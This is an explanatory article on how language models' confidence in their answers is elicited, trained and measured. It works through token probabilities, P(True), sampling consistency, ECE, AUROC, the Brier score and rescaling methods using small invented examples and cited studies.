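# Calibration of language model confidence: asking for it, training it, and measuring it with ECE and AUROC

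## What it means for a language model to state its confidence

A language model's wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones, so researchers look for a way to attach a confidence to each answer. This is a number between 0 and 1, given as the probability that the answer is correct. Calibration is how well these numbers match how often the answers are correct. If a model gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be right. The idea is much older than language models, and Glenn Brier published a score for probability forecasts of the weather in 1950.

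*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) illustrates why calibration matters in practice with two models that are each right 90% of the time. One gives low confidence to its errors, so a user can see which answers to check. The other model's errors look the same as its correct answers, so its 90% accuracy is much less useful.

The formal definition, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) give it in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, amounts to this: a model's confidences are perfectly calibrated if, for every p from 0 to 1,

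Pr(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p.

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p is correct. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so nobody can check it on a single answer. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, regardless of confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of the exact values. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

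### Why the probability of a text is not the probability of a claim

A model already produces probabilities as it writes, and it would be convenient if they could serve as confidences. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is then a product, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out as the basis of nearly all current models:

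P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose a model is asked "Who was the third president of the United States?" In this invented example, it gives "Thomas" a probability of 0.30 as the first token and then gives "Jefferson" 0.90, so the answer "Thomas Jefferson" has probability 0.27. The model may also give 0.12 to plain "Jefferson" and 0.06 to "It was Thomas Jefferson". All three answers make the same claim, and their probabilities add up to 0.45. Using 0.27 as the model's confidence mixes its choice of wording with its chance of being right.

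Lin and colleagues make the general point that these probabilities describe uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, so when a claim has many paraphrases, each can have a low probability. Adding up the paraphrases' probabilities works for a short answer, but a complicated answer has a vast number of paraphrases, and it is unclear which wordings count as one.

The effect is large enough to change which answer gets the highest probability. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which North American nation has the most people. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when they replaced "USA" with the rarer spelling "U.S. of A.", "Canada" got the higher probability.

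A longer answer also tends to get a lower probability, because each additional token multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1. A common remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which turns the 0.27 above into about 0.52. This removes the penalty for length, but probability is still split among paraphrases, and the same answer now has two token-based confidences, depending on whether the product or the geometric mean is used.

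Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this if the model sees the options and replies with a letter, since each answer is then a single token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used that format for its best-calibrated results. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models and found that the probability of the chosen letter became a better guide to correctness as the models improved. For free-form answers, however, the length-adjusted probability was generally a poor predictor of correctness.

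The token probability of an answer depends on the text before it, so even a fixed wording has no single probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested this with answers from five open models on four question sets. It measured the length-adjusted probability of each unchanged answer twice, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had originally produced it. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. After the bare question, the average was below the model's accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, which would suggest underconfidence; after the original prompt, it was above accuracy in all 20, which would suggest overconfidence.

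### The other sources of confidence

Token probability is only one way to measure a model's confidence. The table shows the main methods applied to the question about the third president and, where a method needs a particular answer, to "Thomas Jefferson".

| Source | How the number arises | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Multiply the probabilities of "Thomas" and "Jefferson" | This wording of the answer |
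| P(True) | Show the model the question and the answer, ask whether the answer is true, and take the probability of "True" | This answer |
| Sampling consistency | Ask several times and count the share of replies that name Jefferson | The spread of the model's answers |
| Verbalised confidence | Ask for a percentage and take the one the model writes | This answer, or the question, depending on the request |
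| P(IK) | Show the question alone and take the output of a trained estimator | The model's chance of getting the question right |
| Probe | Feed the model's internal activations to a small trained classifier | This answer, or the question, depending on the training |

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True) and P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". For P(True), their prompt repeats the question, gives a proposed answer, and offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The confidence is the probability the model assigns to the "True" option. Paraphrases don't compete for probability under this method, so "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson" can both score high. The confidence still comes from token probabilities, but they are now the probabilities of a verdict on the answer.

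Sampling consistency needs no access to probabilities. An example prompt in the same study lists five replies to the question about the third president: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson, and George Washington. Jefferson appears in two of the five, so the confidence is 0.4. With longer answers, someone has to decide which replies agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups two replies together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. It then measures how widely the replies scatter over the groups. Across 30 combinations of task and model, this scatter reached an AUROC (the chance that a random correct answer ranks above a random wrong one) of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the same calculation on raw wordings. This suggests that much of what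 looks like doubt in a model's output is variation in phrasing.

Repeated sampling requires generating several complete answers per question, and it cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. It also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature zero, all the replies are the same, so the confidence is always 1.

Verbalised confidence, where the model writes "61%" or "medium", is the only one of these that an ordinary user sees. It works with any system that produces text. But the model produces the percentage the same way it produces the answer, as a string of tokens, and nothing in that process guarantees that answers marked "90%" are right nine times in ten. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, when simply asked for a percentage, chat-style models with 3 to 9 billion parameters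 (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether or not the answer is correct.

P(IK) and probes require training. To build P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know" to the training set, which pushes the estimate towards two thirds. They attached an extra output to the model to produce the estimate, and trained the whole model along with it. Training a probe leaves the model unchanged. Kapoor and colleagues used a small neural network that takes the activations of the model's last layer, after the model has processed the question and a proposed answer, and returns a probability that the answer is correct.

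P(IK) is easy to confuse with P(True), but it applies to the question rather than to a particular answer. Suppose again that the model names Jefferson 45% of the time and somebody else otherwise. The right value of P(IK) is 0.45. The ideal confidence in "Thomas Jefferson" is 1, because that answer is correct, and the ideal confidence in "James Monroe" is 0. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the two targets capability calibration and response calibration. The targets are equal only when the model's replies to a question are all right or all wrong.

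A high chance of answering correctly need not imply knowledge, either. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, which would be right about 75% of the time if it picked integers at random.

### Asking for a confidence and training one

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The first round of training, on enormous amounts of text, teaches the model to predict the next token and fixes its weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them, 175 billion in the case of GPT-3. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that an input x yields

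h = W₀x + BAx,

and training changes only B and A. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size found in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. If B has two columns and A two rows, together they have 49,152. Hu and colleagues found that matrices this thin can be enough, and that LoRA can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. This is much of the reason why university groups can run calibration experiments on sizeable models.

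Most chat models also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of several replies is best, and train a reward model to predict those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model so that replies the reward model scores highly become more likely. These scores reflect what people prefer, which may not include accurate statements of doubt. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Both methods change token probabilities for reasons other than calibration.

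A language model's confidence can be both "verbalised" and "fine-tuned", though discussions of the subject sometimes treat the two as alternatives. "Verbalised" means that the model writes its confidence as text, and "fine-tuned" means that someone trained the model to produce it. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to verbalise its confidence, using about 10,000 arithmetic questions. Each example paired a question and GPT-3's own answer with a percentage, which was the share of questions of that type that GPT-3 got right. Confidence can also be fine-tuned without being verbalised. Kapoor and colleagues used LoRA to train models to choose between two tokens standing for "no" and "yes", and took the probability of "yes" as the confidence, which doesn't appear in the text that users see.

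The difference between prompting alone and training on graded answers matters more. Graded answers are the model's own answers, each marked right or wrong. A prompt can draw only on whatever connection earlier training left between a phrase like "80% sure" and actual success. Human writing is a doubtful source for that connection because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, most people are badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. Even a well-calibrated writer would be describing their own abilities, which differ from the model's. GPT-3, for example, outperformed most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse than they do at multiplying three small numbers. Unlike human writing, graded answers record how often this particular model is right. In Kapoor and colleagues' experiments, training on about a thousand of them was enough to beat the methods that use no training.

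Grades can also be crude. The labels in the GPT-3 study were averages over a type of question, so "10 × 10 = 100" could receive a low confidence merely because two-digit multiplication is usually hard for the model. A model trained on such labels might learn to recognise hard types of question and state the matching percentage without examining its answer, and its percentages could still be right on average.

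We can therefore ask three questions about any confidence a model gives. The first is whether the numbers are right on average, which is usually measured with expected calibration error (ECE). The second is whether they separate right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. The Brier score combines these two properties. The third is whether the numbers match the model's internal confidence. ECE and AUROC can't determine this because they compare the numbers only with the answer key.

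## How ECE and AUROC are computed and what each one misses

An example with ten graded answers shows how ECE and AUROC work and where their results differ. Suppose three systems answer the same ten questions, get the same six right, and differ only in the confidence they give.

| System | Confidence on the six correct answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all six | 60% on all four |
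| B | 99% on all six | 91% on all four |
| C | 80% on four, 40% on two | 80% on one, 40% on three |

A's 60% matches its success rate but doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. B's numbers are much too high, yet a user who rejected everything below 95% would catch every error. C's numbers are right on average, and they partly separate right answers from wrong ones, since its 80% answers are right more often than its 40% answers.

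### Expected calibration error and the reliability diagram

An ECE calculation begins by sorting the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on). Each bin b has an accuracy, acc(b), and a mean confidence, conf(b). ECE is the average gap between the two, where each bin counts in proportion to its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

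Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all bins. A's answers all fall into one bin, where accuracy and mean confidence are both 60%, so its ECE is 0. C's answers fall into two bins. Four of the five answers at 80% are right, and two of the five at 40% are right, so C's ECE is also 0. B's answers all fall into the top bin, where mean confidence is 95.8% and accuracy is 60%, so its ECE is 0.358.

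Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, defined ECE for two-class classifiers. They used ten bins and compared the predicted probability of one class with the share of cases that belonged to it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, applied ECE to networks with many classes and compared a network's confidence in its chosen class with how often that choice was right. Language model studies generally use this version. Guo and colleagues found that neural networks had become more accurate but less well calibrated. On a test of sorting small images into 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, while a five-layer network of 1990s design had an ECE of 4.9%. *VOLTA* (2026) credits their paper with popularizing ECE, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still describes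 it as the measure publications usually report.

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model's bins lie on the diagonal. Bins below the diagonal show overconfidence, and bins above it show underconfidence. A has one point on the diagonal, C has two, and B has one far below it.

Unlike ECE, the diagram shows which confidence levels are miscalibrated. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) trained small models to bring their verbalised confidence closer to an adjusted form of P(True). For Llama 3.2-3B, ECE fell from 0.170 to 0.050. Before training, the answers the model gave with near-100% confidence were often wrong. The diagrams show that the top bin was empty after training, so the model had stopped giving such high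 confidence.

Guo and colleagues warn that a plain reliability diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a bar far from the diagonal may represent a few answers or thousands. Lin and colleagues draw larger markers for bins with more answers, and *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses darker bars.

### AUROC as a count of pairs and as a curve

AUROC is the average score over all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the correct answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two confidences are equal, and 0 otherwise.

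All 24 of A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. All 24 of B's are wins, so its AUROC is 1. For C, the four correct answers at 80% each beat the three wrong ones at 40%, which makes 12 wins. Those four also tie with the wrong answer at 80%, and the two correct answers at 40% each tie with the three wrong ones at 40%, which makes 10 ties. The other two pairs are losses. Each tie counts as half a win, so C's AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 17/24, or about 0.71.

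AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Suppose a user accepts only answers above some confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold admits more correct answers but also more wrong ones. For every threshold, the curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted.

With C, a threshold above 80% accepts nothing. Lowering it to 80% accepts four of the six correct answers and one of the four wrong ones, which gives the point (0.25, 0.67). Lowering it to 40% accepts everything, which gives the point (1, 1). Connecting the origin and these two points in order with straight lines gives C's curve, and the area under it is 0.083 + 0.625 = 0.708, the same 17/24. A's curve is the diagonal. B's curve runs straight up to the top-left corner, because a threshold between 91% and 99% accepts every correct answer and no wrong one.

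### Low ECE without discrimination

A real model can behave much like System A. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asking it to reason step by step and then state its confidence. GPT-4 got 93.6% of the answers right and gave every one of them a confidence of 100%. All the answers fall into one bin with a gap of 6.4 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.064, which looks very good. But every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, and the stated confidence doesn't help find the errors.

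If a model always states 100% confidence, its ECE equals its error rate, so ECE falls as the model becomes more accurate, even though the stated confidence never changes. With a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning, GPT-4's ECE on GSM8K was 0.31 and its AUROC was 0.81. Step-by-step reasoning cut ECE to about a fifth of that by making the answers more accurate, but it also made the confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

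Confidence scores can also have a low ECE but discriminate weakly in languages a model handles poorly. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence in true and false statements in eight languages. Its method compares how probable a statement is after a description of true statements with how probable it is after a description of false ones. The method had an ECE of 0.064 and an AUROC of 0.60 in Thai, and an ECE of 0.158 and an AUROC of 0.78 in English. It scored much better on ECE in Thai, even though its confidence there only weakly separated true statements from false ones.

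### How the bins change ECE

Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel inside a bin. Suppose half of a model's answers have 81% confidence and are right 70% of the time, while the other half have 89% confidence and are always right. Each half is off by 11 percentage points. But both halves fall into the bin from 80 to 90%, where the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is 0.

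In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. They also prove that for any choice of bins, some model has a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. The effect is smaller in practice but still large enough to matter. When they tested an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins. Using finer bins, they found that the error was at least twice as large.

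The same cancellation can happen between subjects. If a model gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time in history and 50% of the time in law, its ECE is 0.20 in each subject but 0 in a test that mixes them equally. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several hospitals, computes ECE for each held-out set and then averages the results for this reason.

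More bins reduce cancellation, but they also leave fewer answers in each bin, so chance raises ECE more. If ten answers each have 50% confidence and a 50% chance of being right, exactly five will be right only about a quarter of the time. Any other result counts as an error, whether too many are right or too few. The expected gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.12 with ten answers, 0.04 with a hundred, and 0.013 with a thousand.

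System C's ECE of exactly 0 is therefore partly luck. If its chances of being right are 80% and 40%, a new test with five answers at each level would give an ECE of 0.15 on average. Ten answers are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge calibration.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) examined this bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They gave a perfectly calibrated artificial model the same spread of confidences as a real image classifier, drew 200 answers at a time, and computed ECE with 15 bins. Over a million repetitions, the ECE was consistently well above the true value of zero. They found the bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, so a small test can hide the difference between a very good model and a mediocre one. They prefer to read the E in ECE as "estimated" because the measure is not a true mathematical expectation.

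The bias can also lead researchers to choose the wrong correction method. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose the best of three correction methods for each of ten image classifiers. Their choices matched those based on a more careful estimate of the true error in three cases with ordinary ECE and in seven with their own version. Their version puts the same number of answers in each bin and keeps adding bins as long as accuracy never drops from one bin to the next.

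*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out that bins with equal numbers of answers matter most when a model is usually confident, because most of its answers then fall into the last few equal-width bins. Suppose 50 answers have a confidence of 92% and 40 of them are right, while another 50 have a confidence of 98% and all are right. With ten equal-width bins, all 100 answers fall into one bin with a mean confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, so the ECE is 0.05. Two equal-count bins separate the groups, whose gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.12 and 0.02, so the ECE is 0.07. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins came closer to the true calibration error than equal-width bins for every binned measure they tested.

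Equal-count bins are awkward for verbalised confidence, however. If a model gives 60 of 100 answers exactly 90% confidence, some bin boundary has to split those answers arbitrarily. When a model uses only a few numbers, it is simpler to give each number its own bin. This also prevents overconfidence at one level from cancelling underconfidence at another, though the estimate for a rarely used number is still noisy.

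*TCE* (2023), which proposes a calibration measure based on statistical tests, reports that there is no established view of which bins are best. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the 2015 definition left the details of binning open. These details affect even System B's ECE, which rises from 0.358 to 0.370 with 15 equal-width bins instead of ten, because a boundary at 93.3% then separates its 91% answers from its 99% answers. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of answers, the number of bins and how the bins were chosen, and small differences between ECEs from different papers are often meaningless.

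### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC needs no bins, but it uses only the order of the confidences. B would still get a perfect 1 if its confidence were 2% on every correct answer and 1% on every wrong one. The right order is enough for a program that sends the least certain tenth of the answers to a human, but a doctor who reads "91%" and has to decide whether to order another test needs the number itself to be accurate.

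Ties have a large effect on AUROC when a model uses only a few different confidence values, as most models do when they write their confidence as text. Ten of C's 24 pairs are ties. Counting each as half a win gives an AUROC of 0.71, but a program that counted ties as losses would give 0.50, and one that counted them as wins would give 0.92. Coarse values also limit the AUROC a model can reach, because rounding two different confidences to the same "90%" replaces a win with a tie. This puts verbalised confidence at a disadvantage against a probe or a token probability, which rarely gives two answers the same value.

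AUROC can mislead when used to compare models, because each model's score is computed from pairs of its own right and wrong answers. Suppose two models give identical confidences to the same ten questions: 90% on four, 60% on three and 20% on three. The first model gets only the four 90% questions right. All its correct answers rank above all its wrong ones, so its AUROC is 1. The second model also gets two of the 60% questions right. These tie with the third 60% question, which it gets wrong, so its AUROC is 23/24, or 0.96. The second model has the lower AUROC even though it is more accurate and has a lower ECE, 0.12 compared with 0.28 for the first.

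A mix of easy and hard subjects can also produce good ECE and AUROC scores when confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within each subject. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 arithmetic questions and 30 of 100 law questions right, and gives 90% confidence to every arithmetic answer and 30% to every law answer. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC over all 200 answers is 0.81. Within each subject, however, the AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the same confidence.

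Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, used a test that rules out this explanation. They trained a separate model to predict whether answers from seven language models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, were correct, then looked at the 397 test questions that at least one of the seven got right and at least one got wrong. All answers to the same question share its difficulty, so recognising hard questions doesn't help rank them. The predictor still ranked correct answers above wrong ones, which suggests that it used the content of the answers as well as the type of question.

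AUROC also becomes less precise when errors are rare, because every pair it compares then includes one of the same few wrong answers. It can be fairly high even when most of the answers flagged as likely errors are correct. Xiong and colleagues therefore also report measures based on precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are wrong (or right, if the aim is to find correct answers).

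### Why rescaling can repair ECE but not AUROC

A correction that changes the confidences but keeps their order can reduce ECE to almost zero without changing AUROC. The simplest such correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. A classifier converts raw scores for the options into probabilities, and temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by a single number T before that step. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. Researchers choose T using graded answers that they keep separate from the final test.

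For a single confidence c, this amounts to raising the odds, c / (1 − c), to the power 1/T. Suppose a more extreme version of System C gives 94.1% where C gives 80%, and 30.8% where C gives 40%. Its odds are 16 to 1 and 4 to 9, and its ECE is 0.117. Setting T = 2 takes the square roots of those odds, 4 to 1 and 2 to 3, which are C's original 80% and 40%. This lowers the ECE to 0, but the AUROC stays at 17/24 because the answers are still in the same order.

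Temperature scaling isn't enough for System B. Its 91% answers are all wrong, but no temperature can move a confidence from above 50% to below it, because odds greater than 1 stay greater than 1. Platt scaling, an older method, can also shift the confidences up or down. It converts a confidence to its log-odds z, computes az + b with fitted numbers a and b, and converts the result back to a probability. With a = 4 and b = −13.8, B's 99% stays at 99% while its 91% becomes 1%. Its ECE drops to 0.01, and its AUROC is still 1 because any positive a preserves the order of the confidences.

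Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of their 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% and did better than most of the more complicated corrections they tried. Their version adjusts many options at once. It doesn't change which option the network chooses, but it can change the order of confidences between questions. For example, changing T can reverse which has the higher confidence, an answer with one likely alternative or an answer with many unlikely ones. Temperature scaling is guaranteed to leave AUROC unchanged when it acts on a single confidence per answer.

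Hayes and colleagues show the effect in recent language models. Over 1,953 answers, the models' verbalised confidence had an ECE of 0.299. Platt scaling reduced this to 0.034 but left the AUROC at 0.610. A system using the scaled scores could report sensible percentages, but it would be no better at telling which of its answers were wrong.

Some other corrections do change the order. Isotonic regression replaces the confidences with values that never fall as the original confidence rises. Wherever higher confidence went with lower accuracy, it merges the neighbouring levels, so some pairs in which the wrong answer had the higher confidence become ties. In Hayes and colleagues' test, this brought ECE down to 0.009 and raised AUROC slightly, to 0.644. Histogram binning can also reverse the order, because it replaces every confidence with the accuracy of its bin, even if a lower bin is more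 accurate than a higher one. Naeini and colleagues applied it to a simulated classifier that was too simple for its task, and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.84. In a second simulation, with a better classifier, AUROC was already 1.00 and ECE was 0.14. Histogram binning cut the ECE to 0.01, while Platt scaling gave 0.15.

Temperature can also change discrimination if it is applied while the model is still writing. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) fitted a temperature for the individual tokens, sampled several replies, and grouped them by meaning. The temperature changed which replies appeared and how often they agreed, so its effect varied by question. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the fitted temperature improved both calibration and discrimination.

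Correcting a poor ECE usually takes few graded answers. On answers from four models not seen in training, Hayes and colleagues' predictor had an ECE between 0.21 and 0.30. Platt scaling on a hundred graded answers reduced this to between 0.07 and 0.08. The correction holds only for similar questions, because one fitted to easy trivia may be wrong for law. Still, a high ECE on a familiar kind of question is a much smaller problem than a low AUROC, which no order-preserving correction can fix.

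### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number and doesn't use bins. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, so C does best with 0.20, compared with 0.24 for A and 0.331 for B.

Its main theoretical attraction is that it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. The proof is short. Suppose the model believes it is right with probability p but reports q. It expects to score (1 − q)² with probability p, and q² with probability 1 − p. On average that is

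p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on what the model reports. The term before it is smallest when q = p, so any other report makes the expected score worse.

The Brier score squares the error so that accurate confidence gets the best expected score. If it used the plain distance between confidence and outcome, the expected score would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, where p is the chance of being right and q is the reported confidence. With a 70% chance of being right, a model would have an expected score of 0.42 if it reported 70% confidence and 0.30 if it reported 100%. Lower scores are better, so this would reward exaggeration. Under the Brier score, the same two reports have expected scores of 0.21 and 0.30, so the accurate report scores better.

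The logarithmic score, or log loss, is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and researchers commonly use it to fit the temperature in temperature scaling. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score. A single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the log loss infinite, and GPT-4's log loss on GSM8K would be infinite for this reason.

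ECE is not a proper scoring rule. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, which compares calibration methods for predicting the effects of molecules, explains that calibration errors do not measure what statisticians call refinement. System A gets a perfect ECE by giving its average success rate as its confidence in every answer, and more informative confidences could not improve that score.

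The algebra in the proof also splits the Brier score into calibration and refinement. Group the answers by their exact confidence. If a group has confidence c and accuracy a, its average score is (c − a)² + a(1 − a). Averaging the first term over all answers gives the calibration part, and averaging the second gives the refinement part. C's confidences match its accuracies, so its calibration part is 0. Its refinement part is

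½ × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20,

which accounts for its whole score.

| System | ECE (ten equal-width bins) | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.358 | 1 | 0.331 | 0.331 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The refinement part is low when the groups are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. B's is 0 because every answer at 99% is right and every answer at 91% is wrong, so its poor Brier score comes entirely from the values of its confidences. The Platt scaling described above would reduce that score from 0.331 to 0.0001. Rescaling would not improve A's score, because A has only one confidence level and it already matches A's accuracy.

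Statisticians often write refinement as uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty is the Brier score from always stating the overall accuracy, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three systems. Resolution is the reduction from separating the answers into groups with different accuracies. For C this is 0.2² = 0.04, because each group's accuracy is 20 percentage points from the overall accuracy. Some authors, including Kumar et al. and Lin et al., call the part of the Brier score that is not calibration "sharpness".

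The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare Brier scores between models of different accuracy. GPT-4's constant 100% on GSM8K gives a Brier score of 0.064, far below C's 0.20, even though C's confidences carry some information and GPT-4's carry none. A more informative comparison is with the score the same model would get by always stating its own accuracy. C's 0.20 is better than the 0.24 it would get that way, while GPT-4's 0.064 is slightly worse than 0.060. In Srey and colleagues' data, the Brier score was 0.246 in Thai and 0.231 in English. Always stating 50% gives 0.25, so the Thai confidences were barely better than that despite their low ECE.

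### The same names for different measures

Papers use these names inconsistently, and some of the differences are large enough to reverse a comparison. Lin and colleagues report a "MAD", or mean absolute deviation calibration error, for GPT-3. This is ECE with the same number of answers in each bin, so the formula reduces to a plain average of the gaps. Kadavath and colleagues compute the same quantity with ten bins and call it ECE. Guo and colleagues' ECE uses 15 bins of equal width.

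Tian and colleagues define ECE with the squared gap in each bin. Squaring shrinks errors smaller than 1, so B's 0.358 would become 0.128, and GPT-4's 0.064 on GSM8K would become 0.004. Kumar and colleagues also square the gaps in their main measure, but then take the square root of the average, which returns it to the original scale. Tian and colleagues also report a second ECE, which they measure after temperature scaling. A low value there shows how well a confidence can do after correction, which doesn't help a user who reads the model's raw percentages.

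Tian and colleagues' "AUC" is the easiest of their metrics to misread, because many papers, including Naeini and colleagues', use AUC to mean AUROC. Tian and colleagues use it for the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage. The curve shows accuracy for the most confident answers first, then as the rest are added in order of falling confidence. For A, the expected accuracy is 60% at every step, so the area is 0.60. Averaging accuracy over the ten steps gives an area of 0.73 for C and 0.89 for B.

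This AUC depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how well its confidence ranks the answers. GPT-4's uninformative 100% confidence on GSM8K would get 0.936, which would be outstanding as an AUROC. Tian and colleagues report an AUC of 0.418 for GPT-3.5's sampling consistency over ten replies on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. An AUROC that low would mean that wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than correct ones, but an area under the accuracy-coverage curve that low may only mean that most of the answers were wrong.

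Abbreviations can also mislead, because different papers use the same one for different measures. Naeini and colleagues and Guo and colleagues use MCE for maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any single bin. Kumar and colleagues use it for marginal calibration error, which checks the probability of every option, not just the chosen one. TCE stands for true calibration error in Roelofs and colleagues' paper, top-label calibration error in Kumar and colleagues' paper, and a test-based calibration error in the paper titled "TCE".

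## Experiments that ask for confidence in the prompt

The simplest way to get a confidence from a language model is to ask for one. The form of the request has a large effect on ECE and usually a much smaller one on discrimination.

### The prompt formats

Most experiments use one of six formats. The table shows an invented reply in each format to the question about the third US president.

| Format | What the prompt asks for | Example reply | Confidence |
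|---|---|---|---|
| One step | An answer and its probability together | "Thomas Jefferson, 90%" | 0.90 |
| Two steps | An answer, then its probability in a second message | "Thomas Jefferson", then "85%" | 0.85 |
| Several guesses (top-k) | A number k of guesses, each with a probability | "Jefferson 70%, Madison 15%, Monroe 10%" | 0.70 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, then an answer and its probability | "Washington was first and Adams second, so Jefferson, 95%" | 0.95 |
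| Fresh session | In a new conversation, the probability that a given answer is correct | "80%" | 0.80 |
| Words | An answer and a phrase from a list | "Thomas Jefferson, highly likely" | The number assigned to the phrase, such as 0.85 |

The top-k format is based on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before judging their own answer. Tian and colleagues tried the same approach with models. Their prompt doesn't require the probabilities to add up to 1, so a model can give 90% to one guess and 40% to another. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) includes a stricter version, where the probabilities must add up to 1 and open-ended questions include "None of the above" as an option.

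A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning can also ask for the model's confidence in each step. Xiong and colleagues multiplied these confidences to get an overall confidence, so five steps at 95% each give 77%.

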